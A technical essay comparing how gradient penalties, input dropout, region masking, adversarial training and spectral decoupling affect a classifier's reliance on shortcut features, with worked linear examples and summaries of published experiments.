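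When the features are fully redundant, the cross-entropy depends only on a + b. For a given sum, the penalty is lowest when a/b = ‖u‖²/‖v‖². Gradient descent from zero weights reaches this ratio even without a penalty, so in this linear case the L2 penalty lowers the margin but does not change the ratio.

The L2 penalty has more effect when the features differ in reliability. Plain training does not penalise large weights, so it will eventually put one on a faint pattern if that lowers the loss. The L2 penalty discourages this, so it can keep a classifier away from a faint shortcut even when that shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. If the core feature is the faint one, the penalty discourages the classifier from using it. Training examples that contradict the shortcut then help less than they should, because fitting them requires a steep response to the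 core feature, and a strong enough penalty outweighs the benefit of classifying them correctly. In Puli and colleagues' linear problem, for example, the shortcut has ten times the core feature's scale, and the L2 gradient penalty is weight decay, which did little good.

A variant removes this dependence on scale by multiplying each derivative by the value of its input before squaring, which gives λ Σᵢ (xᵢgᵢ)². If each feature is a single number, xᵢgᵢ is that feature's contribution to the logit, apart from its sign. The penalty becomes a² + b² whatever the scale, and redundant features share the margin equally. However, the penalty now depends on the arbitrary choice of which input value counts as zero. For example, a black pixel with value 0 adds nothing to the penalty, however much the network's output would change if the pixel were brighter.

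An experiment by Ross illustrates the preference for strong patterns. Ross trained small convolutional networks on digits, some with an L2 penalty on the gradient of the average log-probability, and then altered test images until each network gave a chosen wrong answer. Eleven people judged the altered images without seeing the original labels. For handwritten digits, they found the wrong answer most plausible in 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network and 2.0% of those made to fool the ordinary one. For photographed house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Fooling the penalised network apparently took more than altering a few inconspicuous pixels; the image had to look something like the other digit. The sample is small, but the results fit the argument. In these datasets the high-amplitude pattern is the digit, so the preference does no harm. Waterbirds is less favourable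 because the background fills most of the picture.

### The L1 penalty and the brightest pixel

Now let each pixel change by at most ε, with no limit on how many change. The worst case shifts every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, and moves the logit by

ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

So the L1 penalty limits the effect of the worst change that alters each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Attackers use this change in the fast gradient sign method.

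The L1 penalty also depends on a pattern's highest contrast in any one pixel, whereas the L2 penalty depends on its Euclidean length. A model can get a contribution a from pattern u with the smallest L1 penalty, |a|/max|uᵢ|, by responding only to the pattern's highest-contrast pixel. For example, a tint of 0.01 spread over 10,000 pixels and a single pixel of contrast 1 both have Euclidean length 1, so the L2 penalty for the same contribution is equal for both, but the L1 penalty is 100 times as large for the tint. Spreading a weak signal over a larger area therefore reduces the L2 penalty for using it but not the L1 penalty.

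When features are fully redundant, L1 puts the whole margin on the one with the higher peak contrast. For example, if each feature occupies one pixel and the peaks are 1.1 and 1.0, L2 divides the margin about 55 to 45, while L1 gives the first feature all of it. If the peaks are equal, every division gives the same L1 penalty. L1 may therefore completely remove either the shortcut or the core feature, depending on a small difference in contrast.

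This reasoning assumes a linear model. Ross tested the L1 penalty on VGG-16, a convolutional image network, using the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. The L1-penalised networks resisted the fast gradient sign method better than L2-penalised ones, as expected from the calculation above, but their gradients were not significantly sparser. Ross concluded that sparsity in pixels may be neither fully achievable nor desirable in complex image tasks. One plausible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it cannot easily ignore one pixel while using its neighbour. For patient records, where each input has its own meaning, Ross points to a case study in which an L1 gradient penalty produced locally sparse models of mortality risk. The tendency of L1 to select among redundant features is therefore better established for tabular data, and for linear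 layers on frozen features, than for pixels.

### When the shortcut correlates with the features the model needs

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested weight penalties on a linear model whose inputs were known causes of the label, unknown causes, and shortcuts. For a linear layer, penalising the weights is the same as penalising the gradient of the layer's output with respect to its inputs. The L1 and L2 penalties applied only to the weights on unknown causes and shortcuts, so the model could use the known causes without penalty. A third penalty, EYE, combines the L1 and L2 norms to favour the known causes.

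In their synthetic data the label is

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the known causes and U₁ and U₂ the unknown ones, all independent. When the shortcut S was a mixture of C₁ and C₂ only, every penalty removed it, since the model could get the same information from inputs that cost nothing. When S was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, L1 moved all the weight from the unknown causes to the shortcut, and L2 spread it over both. The costs explain why. The model used standardised inputs, and after standardising, S needs a weight of 2.29 to do the work of U₁ and U₂, whose weights are 1 and 2. L1 charges 2.29 for the shortcut and 3 for the real causes. L2 charges 5.25 and 5, but a roughly even mixture costs only about 2.6. In a third version S was the label plus noise, and again L1, L2 and EYE all failed.

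Hong and colleagues also derive a condition for the case of one known cause C, one unknown cause U and a shortcut S = δ_c·C + δ_u·U, with a penalty on all three weights. For positive δ_c, L1 drops the shortcut if δ_c + δ_u is at most 1. They recommend standardising the variables because, they say, this makes the sum equal to 1. But the sum is 1 only if C and U are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so for positive coefficients the sum is larger than 1. Standardising therefore removes any advantage the shortcut gets from its scale, but the shortcut still has the advantage of combining several causes in one variable.

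In a further experiment they varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with the unknown causes. Training error was practically zero throughout. The mean squared errors on test data, where the shortcut was random, were:

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 |
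| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 |

The L2 penalty went from removing the error to making it six times as large. The L1 penalty worked until the correlation reached 0.41, where it stopped helping but didn't increase the error.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a proposition in the same paper, which claims that L2 always shrinks the shortcut's weight while L1 may not. The proof shows shrinkage along directions that mix several features, which does not imply that each feature's own weight shrinks. Take a label equal to U and a shortcut that correlates with U at 0.5, both with unit variance. Least squares gives the shortcut no weight. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, U gets 0.89 and the shortcut gets 0.05, because spreading weight across both features reduces the sum of squared weights. L1 leaves the shortcut at zero here. So L2 can make a model rely on a shortcut that it would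 not have used after unpenalised training to convergence.

The experiments on real data used features from frozen networks. In a Colored MNIST where colour matched the label throughout training and reversed at test, raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by nearly 0.9. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where negation words were the shortcut, strengths above 0.01 reduced the shortcut's weights but also made the predictions worse. In both datasets, L1, L2 and EYE shrank the weights of the unknown causes towards zero but still let the shortcut weights vary. In a third task, predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, shortcuts derived from the answer were hard to remove.

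Much of the success on Colored MNIST came from the set-up. Hong and colleagues obtained the known causes from a network that they had trained on digits with random colours, so the model started with a clean core feature that L1 and L2 did not penalise. An ordinary gradient penalty would apply to that feature too. The only method that worked in all the synthetic cases, a weighted L2 penalty, was given the shortcut's tiny causal effect as an input, which effectively identifies the shortcut in advance. When Hong and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small neural network and penalised its first layer, the approach failed even in the easy case, where the shortcut was built from known causes.

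### A pattern on a handful of images

The penalties' task is easier when the shortcut appears in very few training images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a field of random pixel values, to between 1 and 5,000 images of one class. The three standard datasets they used each have 50,000 or 60,000 training images. Their spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of that class by more than 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

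For the strongest random pattern, one to three marked images were enough to raise the score substantially. Patterns spread over the whole image generally scored higher than small ones, as expected if Euclidean length determines how easily a network learns a pattern. The effect also occurred with natural contexts such as autumn scenery, where ten images (under 0.02% of the training set) significantly changed the predictions in five of nine trials.

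Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images: weight decay, adding Gaussian noise to the inputs, and clipping the gradients that update the weights. At suitable strengths, weight decay and noise both lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images carrying the pattern, with little loss on clean images. Clipping could not do this without reducing accuracy. None of the three removed the pattern's influence altogether.

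Their "ℓ2 regularisation" is weight decay, which in a deep network differs from a penalty on input gradients. The noise result is closer to a gradient penalty, given the expansion above. Much of the benefit probably comes from the pattern being rare. A steep response to the pattern raises the gradient penalty on all 60,000 images but lowers the cross-entropy on only a few, so even a weak penalty can outweigh the gain. This argument doesn't apply to Waterbirds, where the background lowers the loss on 95% of the images.

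### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Adversarial training alters each training image to raise the loss as much as possible within a set limit, and then trains on the altered image. For small changes it amounts to a gradient penalty, as the calculations above imply. With a limit of ε on each pixel, the loss rises by ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient; with a limit of ε on Euclidean length, it rises by ε times the unsquared L2 norm. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give an exact version for linear regression. The worst-case squared error on an example is

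(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)²,

where ‖w‖ is the L1 norm of the weights for the per-pixel limit and the L2 norm for the Euclidean one.

They minimised the average of this loss on data with two core inputs and three correlated spurious ones, which add no information once the core inputs are known. Under the Euclidean limit, a larger ε shifted weight to the spurious inputs, because spreading the weights over more inputs reduces their Euclidean length. Under the per-pixel limit, this happened only when the spurious inputs had a larger scale than the core ones. This matches the two-pattern calculation, where the L2 penalty spreads weight and the L1 penalty favours larger amplitude.

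The equivalence is looser in deep networks. The perturbation limits used in practice are large enough for the network's response to curve, the attack takes many steps, and the implied penalty falls on the loss gradient, so it shrinks on images the network classifies confidently. Ross compared L2-penalised networks with adversarially trained ones and found that different adversarial examples fooled them, and that combining the two methods gave more protection on images of house numbers than either alone. Adversarially trained networks can therefore indicate the likely direction of a gradient penalty's effect, but are a poor guide to its size.

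Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty such networks, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with ordinarily trained networks in several ways. The twenty covered two sizes of ResNet and two types of limit, with five values of ε for each type.

| Test | Euclidean limit (L2) | Per-pixel limit (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: larger accuracy loss than ordinary training when backgrounds come from random classes | 9 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 |
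| Waterbirds: larger gap between matching and conflicting backgrounds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, swapping in random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7% and that of the adversarially trained version with the largest Euclidean limit by 18.9%. For Waterbirds, only a new final layer was trained on the frozen networks, so the differences come from the features learned through adversarial training on ImageNet, not from a penalty applied while training on Waterbirds.

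Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could exaggerate such gaps. Two other datasets help to separate the effects. ImageNet-C blurs or otherwise corrupts whole images but leaves the link between object and background intact. Accuracy on it was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary ImageNet accuracy across all the networks. On ObjectNet, which breaks the usual correlations by showing household objects in unusual positions and settings, the fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks.

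In their final experiment, they gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class, and trained networks on versions with a weak or a strong correlation. When the correlation also held at test time, the networks trained with the stronger correlation were more accurate under attack, and their advantage grew to as much as four times their advantage on clean images. The tint is faint at each pixel, but because it covers all 1,024 pixels, its Euclidean length is 32 times its size at a single pixel.

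## How input dropout works

Input dropout changes the training data, whereas spectral decoupling and gradient penalties add a term to the loss. At each training step, the program sets each input value to zero with probability p and divides the surviving values by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, about half the pixels of an image go to zero and the rest double. The division keeps the expected value of each input equal to its original value. At test time, the network receives the full input without rescaling.

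```
for images, labels in batches:            # labels are +1 or -1
    keep = random_uniform(shape(images)) > p
    masked = images * keep / (1 - p)
    loss = mean(log(1 + exp(-labels * network(masked))))
    update_weights(loss)
```

Dropout more often switches off units inside a network than inputs, and this internal form failed in the two-moons experiment. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* that common rates for it have fallen from 0.5 to around 0.1 as training sets have grown.

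Input dropout is meant to make a model learn other features by sometimes removing the shortcut. Suppose a hospital code in a patient record gives an example a margin of 5, so that its gradient factor α is 0.007 and it contributes almost nothing to further learning. When the mask deletes the code, the margin falls to zero and α returns to 0.5. If the code is deleted with probability p = 0.5, the average α over masks is about 0.25, roughly 37 times its previous value. Dropout can therefore reduce gradient starvation, provided the mask removes the whole shortcut and leaves other useful inputs in place.

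Some support for this idea comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to match two altered copies of the same image. *Feature Dropout* (2022) found that alterations that destroy label information can stop one feature from suppressing others, though other researchers had thought such alterations harmful.

A network trained with input dropout can learn other features and still rely on the shortcut. If the hospital code is always +1 or −1, a flexible network can recognise a zero as a missing code. It can then learn to use the code when it is present and other columns when it is missing. Such a network would still rely on the code at test time, when the code is always present. A linear model can't switch in this way because it applies the same weights under every mask.

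### The penalty in a linear model

For a linear model with squared error, the effect of dropout has an exact formula. Let ξᵢ be the number that multiplies input i, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is

1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p).

The output on a masked input is Σᵢ wᵢξᵢxᵢ. Its mean is w·x, and because the program draws the multipliers independently, its variance is p/(1 − p) times Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ². An average squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so the loss on one example, averaged over masks, is

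(y − w·x)² + p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ².

Averaging over the training set gives the penalty

p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ wᵢ² · mean(xᵢ²).

The factor in front of the penalty is 0.11 for p = 0.1, 1 for p = 0.5 and 9 for p = 0.9. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) uses half the squared error as its loss, so its penalty is also half as large.

Multiplying an input by 10 lets a weight one tenth as large produce the same output. The squared weight falls by a factor of 100 and the mean squared input rises by the same factor, so the dropout penalty stays the same. An L2 penalty on the weight would fall by a factor of 100. In the linear problem of Puli and colleagues, where the shortcut had ten times the scale of the core feature, dropout would therefore remove the advantage that weight decay gives the shortcut. The dropout penalty is the variant of the gradient penalty that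 multiplies each derivative by its input, with λ = p/(1 − p), and it also depends on which input value counts as zero.

Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, prove that for deep ReLU networks with squared error, the quality of the best solutions under dropout does not depend on input scale. This is because the first layer's weights can undo any rescaling under every dropout mask. The proof concerns the minimum of the training objective, and they note that rescaling may still change how fast training converges and which minimum it reaches. A network can therefore still learn a high-amplitude shortcut first.

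With input dropout, as with that variant of the gradient penalty, fully redundant features that occupy one input each contribute equally to the logit. If a feature instead fills n inputs, each of which shows it equally well, a total contribution of a spread evenly over them incurs a penalty of a²/n instead of a². The total penalty is therefore smallest when each feature contributes in proportion to the number of inputs it fills. If the bird fills a fifth of the picture and the background the rest, the background supplies four fifths of the logit. Dropout thus favours features that cover a large area, whereas the L2 gradient penalty favours those with high amplitude, so dropout does not help on Waterbirds.

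### Cross-entropy and correlated inputs

With cross-entropy the penalty also depends on confidence. Wager and colleagues expand the loss to second order and get, for each example,

½ · p/(1 − p) · α(1 − α) · Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ².

The factor α(1 − α) shrinks as the margin grows, as it did for Gaussian noise. Dropout therefore puts little penalty on a large weight if the input is zero on most examples and leads to confident predictions on the others. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative inputs that were always active. On test examples with an active informative input, dropout reached 73% accuracy and L2 reached 66%. Dropout also penalises the weight on a rare shortcut less than L2 does, for example when a marker is stamped on a few records and coded as zero on all others.

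The second-order formula is unreliable for large weights, because a deleted input then changes the logit a great deal. Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, analysed the exact penalty, meaning the average loss over masks minus the loss on the full input. They proved that with two positive inputs, p = 0.5 and a positive weight on one of them, the penalty at first falls as the weight on the other rises from zero. Two inputs that both equal 1 on a positive example show the effect:

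| Weights | Margin on the full input | Exact penalty, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 8 and 0 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 0.17 |

Changing the weights from 4 and 0 to 4 and 4 doubles the sum of squared weights but roughly halves the dropout penalty. This is because half of all masks delete the input that a single-input model relies on, returning its loss to 0.69, while only a quarter delete both inputs of a model that uses two. When only one weight is nonzero, the dropout penalty never exceeds 0.69p, however large that weight is, whereas an L2 penalty grows without limit.

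The squared-error and cross-entropy penalties are thus both smaller when weight is spread over inputs that agree. With one core column and one redundant shortcut column, this moves the model away from using the shortcut alone, which gradient starvation would otherwise cause. It moves the model no further than equal weights, where a shortcut that contradicts the core feature brings the logit to zero.

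Dropout can do worse than an L2 penalty when inputs often disagree with one another. Helmbold and Long constructed data in which one input is right 90% of the time and the majority of the other inputs is always right, but only by one vote. The first input is an imperfect shortcut, and the others together form a core feature made of many weak signals. A mild L2 penalty gives a perfect classifier on this data, but dropout with p = 0.5 puts too much weight on the shortcut. The resulting classifier has an error rate of at least 10% when the total number of inputs is even and above 125 (or equal to 4).

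Suppose the core feature is the majority vote of 125 inputs, of which 63 are right and 62 are wrong. After dropout deletes about half of these inputs at random, the majority of those left is right 50% of the time, wrong 43% and tied 7%. Dropout also deletes the shortcut input half the time, but whenever the shortcut is kept, it is still 90% accurate. For most of training, the core feature therefore looks like noise even though it is perfectly predictive without dropout, and the shortcut looks like the best evidence available.

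This analysis concerns linear models. Helmbold and Long show that in deep networks that also drop hidden units, the penalty can depend on the labels and can even be negative, so the formulas are only a guide to such networks.

### Why deleting pixels rarely deletes the shortcut

Suppose input dropout deletes each pixel independently with probability p, and any one of k pixels is enough to reveal the shortcut. The mask hides the shortcut only if it deletes all k pixels, which happens with probability pᵏ.

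| Pixels that reveal the shortcut | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3% | 59% |
| 50 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

The first row describes a shortcut in a single column of tabular data, such as the hospital code. Dropout removes it often at any reasonable rate. The last row describes a patch of colour about seven pixels square. Even if the mask deletes nine tenths of the image, it hides the whole patch on only one training step in 200. A Waterbirds background covers tens of thousands of pixels, so the mask would almost never hide all of it.

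Few natural backgrounds are recognisable from one pixel, so the calculation exaggerates somewhat, but experiments suggest that a small number of pixels is often enough. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs after deleting a random 95% of the pixels, which left 51 of 1,024. On test images reduced in the same way, these networks were right 50–54% of the time, while networks trained on whole images were right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Heavy dropout in effect trains a network to classify images from scattered pixels, and the network may well learn to recognise the background from them.

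Carter and colleagues also showed four people images that kept only the 5% of pixels most important to a network. The people classified 19% of the images correctly, which is above chance. The researchers attribute this to colour, since blue sky suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. If they are right, the masking preserved the background cue but removed most of the object's shape.

The same study tested moderate dropout, deleting 20% of pixels in training and at test time. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

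| Network | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, dropout | CIFAR-10-C, plain | CIFAR-10-C, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.2% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 80.4% |

The networks trained with dropout also needed more pixels to classify an image confidently. Carter and colleagues conjecture that dropout disrupts spurious signals. This is plausible for the signals they studied, which involve only a few pixels. The gain on CIFAR-10-C is weaker evidence, because noise and blur leave the link between object and background intact, and training on damaged images should improve performance on them anyway.

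### Effects that need several inputs at once

Dropout may also suppress the core feature. In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) study interactions. An interaction is the part of the label's dependence on a group of inputs that no smaller group can explain. For example, if the label is positive exactly when two independent inputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative, have the same sign, neither input alone helps predict it.

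If each input is dropped independently with probability p, an interaction among k inputs remains visible only when all k are kept, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.5, that is 50% for a single input, 25% for a pair and 6% for a group of four. Lengerich and colleagues prove that dropout without rescaling shrinks effects by this factor, apart from a correction term that is zero for simple products. They also prove that it slows the learning of interactions by the same factor.

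Rescaling the survivors restores the average of a product but makes it noisier. The variance calculation for a linear model carries over if one of the model's terms is a weight w times a product of k inputs. The penalty on that term is

(1/(1 − p)ᵏ − 1) · w² · mean(product²).

At p = 0.5 the factor in front is 1 for a single input, 3 for a pair, 7 for three inputs and 15 for four. If the core feature is a product of two inputs and a fully redundant shortcut is a single input, the penalty is smallest when the core feature contributes a quarter of the logit. With a product of five inputs, that share falls to 3%.

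To test the theory, Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on pure noise, with 25 inputs and labels unrelated to any of them, so every effect the networks learned was spurious. Dropout reduced these effects, the higher-order ones most. Weight decay did the same only modestly, and at strengths above 0.2 the networks learned to output a constant.

Another experiment added k random columns to a set of newsgroup documents, along with a new class that was correct whenever all k columns exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell as the interaction involved more columns, from 0.375 with one to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On a bicycle-hire dataset whose daily and weekly cycles interact, the best rate was zero. A high rate therefore helps when the interactions in the data are spurious but hurts when accurate predictions depend on them.

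This result is unfavourable for images, because the colour of a lake is close to a sum of single-pixel effects, while the shape of a bill depends on how pixels relate to one another. Dropout may therefore make a network rely even more on the shortcut that plain training already favours. Lengerich and colleagues did not test image shortcuts, and the effect there is probably weaker than you would expect from (1 − p)ᵏ, because an edge spans many pairs of neighbouring pixels and a network can detect it from whichever pairs dropout leaves intact.

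### Masking whole regions

Deleting a connected region partly avoids both problems. It removes neighbouring pixels together, so it can hide a compact shortcut completely, and it leaves the relations between pixels outside the region intact. Cutout, the best-known method, sets a randomly placed square to zero. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), the hidden share of the image varies even with a fixed square size, because the square's centre can fall near an edge of the image. Random Erasing is similar but fills the region differently, and CutMix fills it with a piece of another training image.

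In an image 224 pixels square, a Cutout square with sides of 112 pixels, centred at random, completely covers a marker 20 pixels square 17% of the time if the marker is in the middle and 6% of the time if it is in a corner. To remove the same marker, pixel dropout would have to delete all 400 of its pixels at once. Masks made of many small patches have a similar advantage over pixel dropout. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which corrupts images while training models that reason about pictures and text, found that blacking out random patches of 14 by 14 pixels removed content more effectively than pixel-level noise, which typically left the content recognisable even at high levels. If the program masks a random half of the image's patches, a marker that covers four of them disappears 6% of the time.

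Region masks can still miss the shortcut and cover the core feature instead. *CutMix* (2019) compared maps of where networks respond and observed that Cutout made a network attend to less distinctive parts of an object, such as the belly of a Saint Bernard. This is useful if the dog's head is the dominant cue. But if the shortcut is the water around a bird, a square mask cannot hide all of it without also hiding the bird.

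*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) measured how region masking affects reliance on a shortcut that occurs naturally in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. The researchers added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image and recorded how much overall accuracy fell and accuracy on cartons rose.

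| ResNet-50 trained with | Ordinary accuracy | Fall with watermark (points) | Rise on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 |
| Mixup | 76.1% | 18.6 | 38 |
| Cutout | 77.0% | 18.0 | 32 |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 14.8 | 22 |

Cutout reduced the fall in accuracy by about a third and CutMix by nearly half. But Mixup, which blends two whole images and hides nothing, did almost as well as Cutout, so hiding the watermark may not be the main reason for the improvement. Accuracy on cartons measures the shortcut more directly, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and the difference between Mixup and Cutout is only three images, though CutMix has a clearer lead. Architecture also mattered. The accuracy of a vision transformer trained on the same images without any of these methods fell by 8.7 points, although its accuracy on cartons still rose by 34 points.

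Recent work tends to choose the masked region instead of drawing it at random. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists segmenting and masking shortcut regions among the established remedies applied to the training data. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) masks the parts of a robot's camera image that are irrelevant to its task, building on an earlier finding that masking backgrounds improves accuracy outside the training distribution. A mask that follows an object's outline can remove a background of any size, which neither pixel dropout nor a random square can do, but a person or another model must first locate the object.

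## The penalties compared in a small linear model

In a linear model the score is f(x) = w·x, and every method becomes a penalty on the weights. Three of the four penalties differ only in how much of the second-moment matrix M they use, where Mᵢⱼ is the average of xᵢxⱼ over the training examples. The diagonal entries are the mean squares of the inputs, and the other entries measure how the inputs vary together.

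| Method | Penalty | Part of M it uses |
|---|---|---|
| L2 gradient penalty | λ Σᵢ wᵢ² | none |
| L1 gradient penalty | λ Σᵢ \|wᵢ\| | none |
| Input dropout | λ Σᵢ Mᵢᵢwᵢ² | diagonal |
| Spectral decoupling | λ Σᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ | all of it |

The last row is the mean squared score, expanded. The dropout row is exact for squared error, with λ = p/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate, so p = 0.5 gives λ = 1. To make the four penalties comparable, spectral decoupling here has λ in front of the squared score instead of λ/2.

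Wager and colleagues also describe the dropout row as an L2 penalty applied after rescaling every input to the same mean square. They note that regression software often does this rescaling by default. Standardising the inputs and then fitting a linear model with an L2 penalty therefore applies the dropout penalty without dropping any inputs.

### A shortcut with five times the scale

Take two inputs, x = (y, 5s). The first is the core feature and equals the label. The second is a shortcut whose sign s agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. Both labels are equally common. Write the score as a·y + b·s, where a = w₁ is the core feature's contribution and b = 5w₂ is the shortcut's. The average of y·s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the mean squared error is

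(1 − a)² − 1.6(1 − a)b + b².

The L2 penalty with strength 1 is w₁² + w₂² = a² + b²/25. Adding it and setting both derivatives to zero gives

2a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.8a + 1.04b = 0.8,

with the solution a = 0.278 and b = 0.556. The other penalties need the same steps, except that L1 has a kink at zero. With a = 0, the best b under L1 is 0.70. At that point, raising a from zero lowers the squared error at a rate of 0.88 but raises the penalty at a rate of 1, so a stays at zero.

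| Method | Penalty in a and b | Core (a) | Shortcut (b) | Margin, shortcut agrees | Margin, shortcut disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | a² + b²/25 | 0.278 | 0.556 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| L1 | \|a\| + \|b\|/5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Dropout | a² + b² | 0.405 | 0.238 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Spectral decoupling | a² + 1.6ab + b² | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The L2 and L1 models misclassify every example on which the shortcut disagrees with the label. These examples make up 10% of the training set and half of a test set where the shortcut is random. The dropout model classifies them correctly, but with about a quarter of the margin it has on the others. The spectral decoupling model does not use the shortcut.

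Spectral decoupling deserves less credit here than the table suggests. With labels of +1 and −1,

(y − f)² + f² = 2(f − y/2)² + 1/2,

so the penalty only halves the target, and the core feature can match the new target exactly. Squared error without any penalty would have given a = 1 and b = 0, because only the core feature can bring the error to zero. Spectral decoupling halves that solution, while the other three penalties bring in a shortcut that the unpenalised model had ignored.

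### How scale and strength change the result

If the second input is 0.2s instead of 5s, the L2 penalty is a² + 25b² and the solution is a = 0.494 and b = 0.016. The margin is 0.48 even where the shortcut disagrees, so the same penalty at the same strength now does no harm. The L1 penalty gives a = 0.5 and b = 0. The dropout and spectral decoupling solutions do not change, because rescaling an input changes M and the weights in ways that cancel.

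Between these two cases, the L2 model starts to misclassify the exceptions when the shortcut's scale exceeds about 1.5 times the core feature's. The L1 model starts to do so at about 1.7 times, but its change is more abrupt. It gives the shortcut no weight up to a ratio of 1.25 and the core feature no weight beyond 2.9. At equal scales, L1 does better than dropout because it keeps only the core feature, which is more reliable than the shortcut.

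Returning to a shortcut of scale 5, the solution for an L2 penalty of any strength has

b = 0.8λ/(0.36 + 1.04λ + 0.04λ²).

As λ increases, the shortcut's contribution rises from zero to a peak of 0.625 at λ = 3, then falls as the penalty flattens the whole score. The model misclassifies the exceptions once λ exceeds 0.47. With dropout, it classifies them correctly at every dropout rate, although the shortcut's share of the score on matching examples approaches 44% as the rate nears 1.

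*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a general version of this rise and fall. The core and spurious features are each lists of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the label depends linearly on the core list, plus noise. To measure reliance on the shortcut, Bombari and Mondelli replace an example's core feature with an unrelated one and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In the two-input example, this covariance would be 0.8b. Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, it is zero on average over the label noise. With an L2 penalty it is generally not zero, and their upper bound on it grows with the largest variance of the spurious feature in any direction.

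In practice, a small L2 penalty usually improves accuracy on new data of the same kind, but it can also increase reliance on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli show that under certain conditions, including having many more examples than inputs, the penalty strength with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where this reliance is still rising. In the two-input example, the labels contain no noise, so ordinary test error is lowest with no penalty and the conflict does not arise.

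They also used CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks to test the effect of variance. Evening out the variance of the background pixels before fitting a linear model reduced the model's reliance on the background but raised ordinary test error. The experimenters had to know where the background was, because they treated only those pixels.

### Cross-entropy and limited training time

Squared error pulls every margin towards 1, but plain cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, which makes the two-input example harder. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the same four-point dataset as the simplest case in which a classifier should be able to ignore the shortcut. The max-margin classifier ignores it because (1, 0) is the shortest weight vector for which w₁ + 5w₂ and w₁ − 5w₂ are both at least 1. Gradient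 descent on cross-entropy approaches that direction if it runs long enough.

The weight vector starts out in a very different direction. From zero weights with a learning rate of 0.01, b climbs to about 2 within the first hundred steps, while a reaches only about 0.24. The matching examples' upward pull on b then roughly balances the exceptions' downward pull, so b declines slowly as a grows. The model classifies the exceptions correctly only after roughly 1,000 steps, when a and b are both about 1.4. After that, b settles near 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) while a keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps, so only the shortcut's share of the score goes to zero.

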